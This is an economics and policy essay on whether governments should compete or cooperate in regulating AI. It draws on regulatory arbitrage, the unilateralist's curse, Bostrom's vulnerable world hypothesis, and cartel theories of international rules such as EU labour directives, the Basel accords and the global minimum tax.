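Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under the rules of whichever country suits it best. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) analyses it as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade, and the government then decides whether to pursue the evaders. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did when it withdrew its search engine from China over censorship.

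Lancieri and colleagues described four possible outcomes when many governments regulate AI at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. Companies may adopt the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. The world may also split into separate markets, each with its own AI products. They expected governments to act independently on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where it benefited them.

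They also worry that governments competing for AI companies will end up serving them. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, they argue that these companies captured the privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of a law meant to protect people throughout the European Union. This resembles Sinn's competition of laxity, except that other Europeans bear the harm instead of foreign lenders. Arun (2025) adds in *Silicon Valley Effect* that the major AI companies experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules. Such trials may well produce knowledge, but the people who take the risk have rarely chosen it, and companies elsewhere get much of the benefit.

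The United States, the European Union and China have regulated AI quite differently, so in principle they have been running a trial. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. The EU has a detailed law, and the American government has moved from reporting rules to almost no rules and then to its unofficial licensing of 2026. What anyone has learned from this so far is mostly about costs:

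- Strict rules can delay products. Apple and Meta held back some AI releases in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, though a company that dislikes a law has reason to exaggerate its effects.
- Control over what models may say has not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the leaders. State support and the chance to learn from American models may have made up for the burden.
- Users get round national bans quickly. When Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for four weeks in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, as people turned to tools that disguised their location.

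There is almost no evidence on whether any of these systems makes a catastrophe less likely. None has happened, and regulators would learn little from a decade without one if the yearly chance were one in a thousand. One jurisdiction's rules can also affect safety in another. Europeans use American models, so if European rules made those models safer, Americans would benefit too, and a comparison of the two places would show no difference. The European and American rules are also too new, or have changed too often, for anyone to judge their effects.

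There is also less variety than there appears to be. New York and Illinois have largely followed California, so the three states are running something closer to one trial than to three. But only Illinois requires independent audits, and if auditors there find problems that the companies' own reports missed, the other two states will have learned something useful.

A worldwide cap on training compute would end few trials of this sort, because few countries can host the largest training runs. If the United States and China were the only countries that would otherwise set their own limits, the expected gain from discovery would be 0.56 on the scale above, and a third country would raise it to 0.85. Nearly 200 governments would still be free to try different rules for how doctors, schools and employers use AI, and the results of those trials are much easier to see than the results of different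 compute limits.

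## Does competition work when one country's experiment can harm all?

Rivalry between governments helps people discover good policies only if a failed experiment mostly hurts the country that ran it, and if other countries survive to learn from it. West Germany's tax on interest met both conditions. The country lost capital, its neighbours lost nothing, and any finance minister in Europe could see what had happened. Tiebout's model assumes the first condition, since no town's services in it help or harm the town's neighbours. Both conditions might fail if a laboratory released a deadly virus or a company built an AI system that nobody could stop.

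### A small risk, taken many times

Suppose a country that develops a dangerous technology has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake. If n countries develop it independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Countries that try | Risk to each of them if the damage stays at home | Risk to everyone if the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
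| 20 | 2% | 33% |

If the quality of trials follows a bell curve, going from five trials to twenty raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.70 standard deviations. That makes the extra trials well worth running when failures stay local. When failures spread, the same fifteen trials add nearly 24 percentage points to the chance of ruin, which would leave nobody to copy the best result.

A single authority isn't necessarily safer, because its mistakes can also harm everyone. If it had a 10% chance of a fatal error, perhaps because no rival was pointing out its faults, five countries with a separate 2% chance each would together be slightly safer. And a single authority that took a 2% risk every year would be more likely than not to cause a disaster within 35 years. It is worth having only if it takes fewer risks than competing countries would, or takes them more carefully.

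The countries' mistakes may not be independent either. If all twenty copy one method, they will tend to fail together or not at all, and the total risk falls back towards 2%, but they also learn much less from one another. Rivalry can also raise the 2%, since developers in a hurry have a reason to skip tests.

### Best shots and weakest links

Some goods that cross borders benefit from many attempts. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had usually treated a shared good as the sum of everyone's contributions. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The lowest stretch decides whether the island floods, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest link. By contrast, when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters.

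Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, applied similar categories to relations between states. The AI examples in the table are additions to his scheme.

| What the result depends on | Example | AI benefit or danger |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a drug, or a reliable way to test models |
| Everyone's total effort | Limiting climate change | Reducing fraud and routine cyberattacks that use AI |
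| The weakest effort | Eradicating polio | Preventing the release of an uncontrollable system or an engineered disease |

Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and common standards such as international time.

Competition suits best-shot goods such as new drugs, because whichever country finds one, people elsewhere can eventually take it. But rivals may still provide too little of them. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is worst for these goods, because everyone hopes somebody else will pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of this kind of free-riding on AI safety. Rivals could partly address it by sharing what they find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Boeing and Airbus already cooperate on aviation safety, and argues that some AI safety research likewise gives little competitive advantage.

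Weakest-link goods suffer less from free-riding, because a landowner who skimps on his sea wall floods his own land too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. But self-interest protects the others less when landowners disagree about how high the sea will rise, because one who expects calm weather will build a low wall and waste the money the others spent on theirs. In the fight against smallpox, richer countries could help poorer ones catch up. With AI, the weakest link might be a company that is already rich and sincerely believes its precautions are sufficient.

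### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and that person's estimate is usually too high because it is the highest of many.

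"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses Australia's rabbits as an example. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

Suppose the step's true value is V, which is negative, and F(x) is the chance that a person's error is below x. One person wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N people does so is

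1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a standard bell curve, one person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. Even if nobody is reckless or selfish, the chance that at least one person makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies:

- People can pool their evidence and reasoning. This often fails to end the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous thing to share.
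- Each person can demand a higher estimate before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning is a sign of having overestimated it. If the values of possible steps also follow a standard bell curve, four people should each act only on an estimate above 1. In the example, that cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%.
- People can leave the decision to the group, whatever they privately believe. With five people in the example, a majority vote reduces the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%.

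Obeying the law also avoids the curse if the law covers everyone who could act. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that when laws are national, the same problem arises between countries, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the step. This is awkward for economists who value exit, because a developer who can move will tend to take a risky project to whichever government worries about it least.

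The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a step. If raising a compute cap were worth +1 and five governments each had a veto, at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time. A treaty that needs unanimity to loosen its rules would therefore be biased towards keeping them, even if every member were honest. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds majority is a better design.

History supports the theory of the unilateralist's curse less than one might expect. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to defer so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects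 that people wrongly assume the curse applies to every agent. An agent who allows for the curse can escape most of it, as the higher threshold shows, but a company that expects to profit from going ahead has little reason to doubt its own estimate.

### What Bostrom recommends and what he only analyses

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We might have drawn one in the 1930s if physicists had found that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

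The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

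He describes four ways for this to happen:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors gain a strong reason to do something devastating. Bostrom's footnote on AI imagines a leading developer who must either launch an unsafe system or lose the lead to someone less careful.
- **Type 2b:** a great many people each do slight harm, as in a much worse version of global warming.
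- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger that surprises everyone.

Strict policing within countries could deal with Type 1 if every country did it. Types 2a and 2b mainly require cooperation between governments. A world authority would give little protection against Type 0, since by definition even well-coordinated governments would have gone ahead.

The best-known passage of the essay describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI watches for signs of an attack. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom describes it to show what intensive surveillance could look like, not to propose building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the chance that it is true as a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance,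 but he doesn't say whether that reason outweighs the dangers, which include losing useful competition between states.

His practical suggestions are much more modest. He wants people to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, check the backgrounds of staff in some biology laboratories, and have a few closely watched firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines. But he also warns that a danger might become visible only days before somebody uses it, which would be too late to start building surveillance or international institutions.

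### The case for more inventors

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, replied in a 2022 essay that competition finds protective technologies as well as dangerous ones. Suppose an urn holds two balls, a danger and its antidote. People who draw one at a time get the danger first half the time, but people who draw both at once never get it without the antidote. With more inventors at work, he argues, an antidote is more likely to arrive in time. Faster progress also shortens the wait when the antidote comes late. If a vaccine would normally follow an engineered virus by ten years, doubling the pace of all research cuts the gap to five.

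Tabarrok also argues that governments often fail to serve the common good even when they know how. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet most countries pay them. A world state would face the same lobbies and could spread the cost over billions more people. It would also want the most destructive weapons for itself, to stay in power. And bans mostly restrain the law-abiding. A ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop General Electric from making reactor fuel, but it might not stop North Korea from making bombs.

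Several readers objected in the comments that Tabarrok had presented Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Tabarrok admitted to some sloppy wording but said the confusion was not entirely his fault, since Bostrom himself wrote in his list of policy implications that general protection would need surveillance of the whole world.

A more damaging objection was that inventing an antidote isn't the same as deploying it. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a protective one may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answered that an antidote, properly defined, must be cheap and powerful enough to counter the threat, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. This definition preserves the logic of the urn argument but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. Competition handles best-shot problems well, and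 discovering a vaccine is one, but getting it to enough people is a different kind of problem.

The reader who raised this objection also suggested that strong controls might be needed only for a dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that nobody has shown how to take such powers back from a government afterwards, and neither Bostrom nor the commenters gave him a way to do it. He has a weaker answer to the point that governments could make strict worldwide rules about one technology without forming a world government, and he partly accepts it. He thinks agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good.

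In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, but that he had seen no data showing such a trend. He also worried about designing institutions around extreme cases, because equally extreme stories can be used to argue against strong government. His complaint about data was fair, though he made it before AI models could give attackers much help. A record of past attacks also can't show what a new technology will make possible.

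### Experiments with outside victims

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to take part.

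The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still prevented a great deal of fallout, because fallout depends on the total amount of testing and the three signatories had carried out most of the tests. They did this without a world government and kept competing in nearly everything else, including weapons. Economists who prefer narrow treaties can fairly claim it as a success. But an agreement that left out two important countries would do much less to prevent a disaster that a single failure could cause.

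Research on dangerous viruses is closer to a case where one country's experiment could harm all. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural strains to watch for, while critics feared an accident or a copycat. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. The American government then stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017, but that didn't bind laboratories with other funding.

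Nobody has traced an outbreak to those experiments. The 1977 flu pandemic is more worrying, because the virus closely matched strains from around 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. If they are right, one country's mistake infected people all over the world.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. That worked while few people had the skills and most of them knew one another. By 2018 many laboratories could edit human embryos, and nearly all held back from starting a pregnancy. But He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead, hoping to produce children resistant to HIV. Three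 children were born with edited genes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment shows how one person can override the caution of a whole profession, though ambition may have motivated him as much as optimism did. It is a poor example of a danger to other countries, because the medical risk fell on the three children and any descendants they have. China could therefore deal with the case under its own laws.

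### Which AI harms cross borders?

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts nine areas of AI policy by how much governments would gain from acting together. It considers whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape regulation by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether systems in different countries have to work together. It finds strong benefits from cooperation on model testing, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that provide compute, and tracing the origin of online content. It finds lower or mixed benefits for privacy, bias, the origins of training data and the distribution of chips.

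Looking only at who gets hurt gives a simpler division.

| AI harm | Who suffers? | Can countries safely try different rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software, bad medical advice | Mostly people where the system is in use | Yes, and others can learn from the results |
| Misuse of personal data | Mostly local, though companies move data abroad | Largely |
| Fraud, faked media, cyberattacks | People anywhere | Partly, since each country can improve its own defences |
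| Help with engineering a disease | Possibly everyone | No, if one lax country is enough |
| A system that escapes human control | Possibly everyone | No, unless others could contain it |

Most uses of AI belong in the first two rows, where the economists' case for competition is strong. Experts disagree mainly about the last two. Those who think good defences could contain a rogue system regard safety as partly a best-shot problem and want several strong countries working on it. Those who expect the first uncontrolled system to defeat every defence see safety as purely a weakest-link problem. Nobody can test which view is right without risking an uncontrolled system.

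Another disagreement is whether national rivalry makes governments careless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that a country that drops its safeguards to win the AI race exposes every country, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems nobody controls. Nor does the country gain a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

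Abiri also claims that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. If so, a government has good reasons to regulate on its own, and the case for a treaty is weaker. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports the more common view among researchers who want agreements, that competitive pressure will lead states to neglect safety unless they act together. It adds a practical reason to cooperate, since the global supply chain for AI hardware makes it hard for any government to verify compliance alone.

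The disagreement over chips is sharper. Dennis and colleagues list chip distribution among the areas where international rules bring lower or mixed benefits, while the 2025 draft treaty depends on controlling chips worldwide. They differ partly because their aims differ. By regulating uses, governments can treat local and global harms separately, with national rules for hiring software and shared rules for work on dangerous viruses. A limit on chips or training compute applies before anyone has chosen a use, so it restricts local harms, global harms and benefits together.

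## Do governments use international rules as a cartel?

Governments also agree on common rules where hardly any harm crosses a border. Economists in the field of public choice, who treat politicians and officials as pursuing their own interests, have an explanation. A government that regulates employers or taxes companies on its own may lose capital to its neighbours, but if they all do the same, capital has nowhere better to go. Airlines that want higher fares have a similar problem. Competition law forbids them to solve it by agreeing on prices, but no such law stops governments from agreeing on taxes and regulations.

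Governments can agree to this kind of collusion unanimously because it suits every government that takes part. Raising rivals' costs, the other motive Vaubel considers, requires enough strict governments to outvote the laxer ones.

### Two governments compete for capital

Vaubel compares the two in a diagram, and a few numbers can do the same job. Suppose each government's payoff is

−(own rule − ideal)² + 4 × (other's rule − own rule),

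where a higher number means a stricter rule. The first part is the government's dislike of any rule but its ideal. The second is the capital it gains if the other country is stricter, or loses if the other country is laxer. The first government's ideal is 10 and the second's is 6.

Each extra point of strictness costs a government 4 in lost capital, so when acting alone, each government sets its rule 2 points below its ideal. The last column of the table adds a spillover in which each point that one country's rule falls below 10 causes the other country harm of 5.

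| Outcome | Rules | Payoffs | Payoffs with the spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 8 and 4 | −20 and 12 | −50 and 2 |
| They collude | 10 and 6 | −16 and 16 | −36 and 16 |
| The first imposes 10 on both | 10 and 10 | 0 and −16 | 0 and −16 |

Without the spillover, collusion makes each government better off by 4. The first government would rather impose its own rule, which would make it better off by 20 and the second worse off by 28. The second would reject that and any other common rule, because it gets 12 by acting alone and even a common rule of 6 would give it only 0. With these payoffs, the two can agree on a single rule only if their ideals are less than 1 apart. Vaubel likewise concludes that when national rules differed widely beforehand, a common rule is more likely to be an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

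The table leaves out investors, employers and people looking for work. If the ideals are what citizens want, competition for capital was keeping rules too lax and collusion corrects this. Vaubel thinks they are what politicians and trade unions want, which would mean competition was protecting everyone else, but the algebra fits both views equally well.

The spillover doesn't change what either government does alone, because the harm falls on the other country. But it changes the imposed rule from the worst of the three options to the best. Without the spillover, the combined payoff is −16 under the imposed rule and −8 when each government acts alone. With the spillover, the imposed rule still gives −16, while acting alone gives −48 and collusion gives −20. The imposed rule is still a little too strict, because a rule of 8.5 for the second country would bring the total to −13.75.

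In both cases the first government votes for the rule and the second votes against it, so an observer couldn't distinguish a cartel from a remedy by the votes alone. The observer would learn more from whether the first government could compensate the second. Without the spillover, the first gains 20 and the second loses 28, so the first can't cover the second's loss out of its gain. With the spillover, the first gains 50 and the second loses only 18, so it can.

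### Votes on labour rules

Boockmann and Vaubel tested the theory on governments' votes in the International Labour Organization (ILO) committees that drafted labour standards between 1980 and 1998. They used four indices to measure how strict each country's labour law was. Governments with strict laws at home tended to vote for tighter international standards, perhaps only because they believed in strict rules. But the strictness of domestic law affected votes considerably more when a proposed standard would raise labour costs in member countries. Boockmann and Vaubel take this as a sign that strict countries were trying to raise other countries' costs.

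A more innocent reading is that lax countries tend to vote against costly standards because those standards hurt them most. That alone would widen the voting gap between strict and lax countries, even if the strict ones had no interest in raising their rivals' costs. ILO standards also bind only the countries that ratify them, so voting for one is a weak way to burden a competitor.

European Union law is a better test of whether governments use international rules as a cartel, because it can bind members that vote against it. Until 1987, labour directives needed unanimity, and they were rare and mild. A treaty change then let a large majority of governments, called a qualified majority, decide on health and safety at work. Vaubel counts more than 40 labour-market directives from 1989 on, including revisions of earlier ones.

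If governments colluded to escape competition, one might expect them to have begun cutting their own rules beforehand. Vaubel found no striking tendency to do so. An index of employment protection in ten member states did not fall before 1986 and fell only very slightly between 1986 and 1991, when protection was still historically high everywhere except Spain. A clearer decline followed the freeing of capital movements after 1991. Governments started to guard against a race to the bottom when it had hardly begun, though they may have anticipated it.

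Vaubel has better evidence that governments use common rules to raise their rivals' costs. He examined four labour directives that governments contested after the EU began publishing their votes in 1993. Britain, which had perhaps the least regulated labour market in the Union, was among the dissenters every time. One of the directives limited the working week to 48 hours. In 1990, 16% of British workers worked longer than that, compared with 6.8% across the Community. A unanimous vote doesn't always mean that governments agreed. Britain and Ireland opposed a 2002 directive on consulting employees, but voted for it when they found they couldn't block it.

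But a majority that sincerely worried about tired workers would have voted the same way, and there are only four cases. A 1989 directive on machinery was stricter than any member's existing law. This fits the model, in which the strict government tightens its own rule from 8 to 10 once it no longer fears losing capital. It also fits the simpler explanation that officials wanted safer machines.

Vaubel adds that ministers can collude against people in their own countries. A labour minister who would lose an argument in the cabinet or in parliament might win it in Brussels, where neither had much control. Governments can also buy one another's consent with other people's money. In 1991 Spain at first opposed wider majority voting on labour rules, but agreed after richer members created a fund for poorer ones. Employers, who would bear much of the cost of the rules, had no vote. So although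 compensation between governments is a useful sign of a real joint gain, it doesn't prove that citizens gained.

A cartel can also lose business to outsiders. In 2001 the EU required every member to give artists and their heirs a share of the price when someone resells their work. Four countries without such a royalty opposed the rule at first because they feared for their art markets. London alone had about 70% of the EU's art trade. Vaubel thinks the main winners were Switzerland and New York, which had no royalty.

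### Bank capital and Japanese competition

The 1988 Basel Accord required internationally active banks to have capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted loans. The usual argument for such an agreement is that regulators acting together can make their banks safer without making them less competitive, which a regulator acting alone cannot do.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, concluded that the United States wanted an international agreement on bank capital in order to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the agreement offered no joint gain. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which could not repay. Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion to the International Monetary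 Fund's rescue but demanded stricter capital rules in return. The banks protested that they would lose business to Japanese rivals with laxer rules, so Congress made the stricter rules depend on an international agreement.

If American politicians meant the 1988 Basle Accord to help American banks at the expense of Japanese ones, it seems to have failed. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32% from the accord, while the effect on other banks' shareholders was not statistically significant. Bryce Quillin, who studied how Japan put the accord into practice, argues that Japan had a good deal of influence over the final draft. Share prices don't show what American politicians intended, since an attempt to hurt a rival may backfire, but they are evidence against the claim that the accord redistributed income to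 American banks.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, explains why other countries adopted the standard without anyone forcing them. Banks whose home country ignored it risked looking unsafe to their partners. There was also a real spillover, because one bank's failure can bring down others that have lent to it. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks, including loans, made up about 58% of the total assets of banks in reporting countries. But Simmons argues that the dominant financial centres, above all the United States, imposed most of the common financial rules of the period, and that smaller countries might have preferred no change.

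A later agreement, Basel III, allowed another test. It raised capital requirements again, and analysts expected it to cost European and Japanese banks more than American ones. *Credibility and Distributional Effects of International Banking Regulations* (Wilf, 2013) compared American bank shares with those of similar non-financial firms on five days when regulators announced progress. On the first day, bank shares did 1.43% worse than expected, and the net effect over all five was also negative. If the rules were meant to help American banks by burdening their rivals more, investors did not expect them to succeed.

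Oatley's criticism of the 1988 accord applies whatever the motive for it was. The accord treated a loan to a top-rated company and a loan to a heavily indebted start-up as equally risky, which encouraged banks to lend to the start-up at a higher interest rate. When regulators tried to correct this, German officials delayed the proposals in order to protect an advantage for German banks. Once a common rule affects who wins business, every attempt to improve it reopens the dispute over who should benefit.

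### A minimum price for tax

The global minimum tax comes closest to an openly declared cartel, because limiting tax competition is one of its stated purposes. It sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of multinational companies with revenue above €750 million. More than 135 countries and jurisdictions joined the initiative behind it in 2021.

Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%, below the 15% minimum. The country where its parent company is based can collect the missing €6 million, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country can also collect the €6 million first, with its own top-up tax. A member of an ordinary cartel wins customers by secretly cutting its price, but a country that cuts its rate below 15% mostly gives money to other treasuries.

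The United States, the most powerful member, obtained an exemption anyway. President Trump withdrew the country in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to American companies. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, he later dropped the threat, and 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted a compromise in January 2026. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that companies with American parents no longer face the two rules that let other countries collect top-ups on profits earned elsewhere, in recognition of America's own minimum taxes. They must still pay a host country's own top-up tax, according to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2*. The campaigners Milin and Georges still prefer this to abandoning the tax, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves,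 But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

Some low-tax countries expect to gain revenue from the global minimum corporate tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. A cartel theorist would expect this, since cartel members earn more on each sale while the cartel holds. But Speck asks whether governments will now compete through lax regulation and special incentives instead of low tax rates.

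### Rodrik's test

If cartels and remedies can produce the same votes, it may help to ask who pays when a country goes its own way. Rodrik (2021), in *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement*, uses this question to sort policies into three groups:

- With a global commons, a country pays for its own restraint and nearly all the benefit goes to others, as when it cuts greenhouse gas emissions.
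- A beggar-thy-neighbour policy benefits a country only by harming others, and leaves the world poorer overall. An example is restricting exports of a rare metal to force up its price.
- A beggar-thyself policy may hurt foreigners too, but the country that adopts it bears most of the cost. Most tariffs are like this, because they make the country's own consumers pay more.

Rodrik, a Harvard economist, sees good grounds for binding international rules on the commons and on beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which benefit one country at the expense of others. He finds the case very weak for beggar-thyself policies, which mainly harm the country that adopts them. He argues that international officials can't reliably tell a mistake from a sensible local choice, and that democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. Lobbyists can also capture international bodies. He notes that drug companies,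 which have sought stricter patents worldwide, spend far more than any other industry on lobbying over American trade policy.

Most European labour rules do badly on this test, because if British employees work 50 hours a week, the harm falls mostly on people in Britain. Limits on CFCs pass it easily. The minimum tax falls in between. Rodrik classes pure tax havens as beggar-thy-neighbour, because they attract profits on paper but hardly any real investment, but he would let a country like Ireland use low taxes to attract factories. The minimum tax partly reflects this distinction by exempting a modest return on a company's wages, buildings and equipment in each country. Rodrik also expected pure havens to lose from an end to tax competition, but Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now forecast the opposite.

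Bank regulation is a harder case for Rodrik. He calls lax financial rules a beggar-thyself policy because Americans were the first to suffer from theirs in 2008. But the foreign lenders Sinn describes, and lending between banks, suggest that much of the damage can fall abroad. Rodrik gives no figure for how much harm must cross a border before a national mistake becomes other countries' business.

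### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule that passes Rodrik's test can still make somebody rich. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South for different reasons. Baptists wanted less drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for a ban that also benefited the bootleggers.

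The campaign against CFCs had both kinds of supporter. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted limits for years. Around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its research on replacements because they would cost more and few customers would choose them while CFCs were legal. American firms had also lost most of their aerosol market to a national ban in 1978, while many foreign competitors carried on. In 1986 DuPont backed an international limit, which would bind its rivals and create a market for the replacements. Two years later it promised to stop making CFCs.

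DuPont's interest in the limit was no reason to doubt that CFCs were destroying ozone, because the evidence came largely from scientists who didn't sell refrigerants. But private interests can affect the form of a rule, and the American government at first gave producers free allowances based on their past output. With less to sell, producers could charge more, and officials expected them to make billions of dollars in windfall profits. Congress took back part of this with a tax on CFCs from 1990. Protecting the ozone layer required less CFC production regardless of who kept the extra money.

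### Who would gain from limits on AI?

Leading AI companies could gain from a cap on training compute. Each spends heavily on larger training runs partly because its rivals do, and a cap would let them all stop at once. Competition law might prevent them from agreeing to do this among themselves. If the cap let them keep the larger models they already had, it would also shut out newcomers. But the leading companies would lose the sales that better models would have brought, and competitors below the cap could catch up.

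AI companies' lobbying doesn't look like that of a united cartel. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful models. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended bill, which the governor vetoed. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, while OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict state laws.

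David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic that October of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei and Pachocki's 2026 calls for slower development are closer to what a cartel would want, since a slowdown would restrain all the leading companies together. But people who sincerely believed in the danger would say the same things, so, as with CFCs, it makes more sense to look at the evidence of danger and the details of the rule. A cap that exempted existing models would deserve more suspicion than one that also restricted them. The American state laws apply their heavier duties only to companies with large revenues, which is the opposite of what an incumbent trying to keep out small rivals would ask for.

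Chip makers have less to gain. Competing producers can profit from a legal limit on output because it raises the price, which they couldn't do separately. But Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and a company in that position can already choose the most profitable level of output. A limit below that level would reduce its profits, and Nvidia has lobbied hard against American restrictions on its exports. Companies that already own many chips might do better, because a limit on new ones would make theirs scarcer.

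How a limit affects leading states depends largely on which countries it binds. The Federalist Society's *Domestic Regulation and International Trade* (2000), by Ronald Cass and John Haring, describes export controls as a way of raising a rival country's costs. Western controls made the Soviet Union spend more on espionage, bribery and inefficient copies, even when they failed to keep technology from it. Controls on AI chips can do the same to China. A treaty under which the United States and China jointly controlled the chip supply would put India, Europe and all other countries in the position of the second government in the model.

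Cass and Haring also suggest why officials might favour strict controls even without lobbying. They borrow an argument about drug regulators, whom the public blames for approving a harmful drug but seldom for delaying a good one. An official who let a dangerous AI model through would face similar blame, while few people would know what a blocked model might have done for them. These critics of harmonisation still accept a clear role for international agreements where harm crosses borders and no country can control it alone.

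Rodrik's test would leave biased hiring software to national governments and apply international rules to the release of an engineered disease or an uncontrollable AI system. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if such a disaster killed people everywhere, about 96% of the victims would live in other countries, while American companies and their shareholders would have collected much of the profit.

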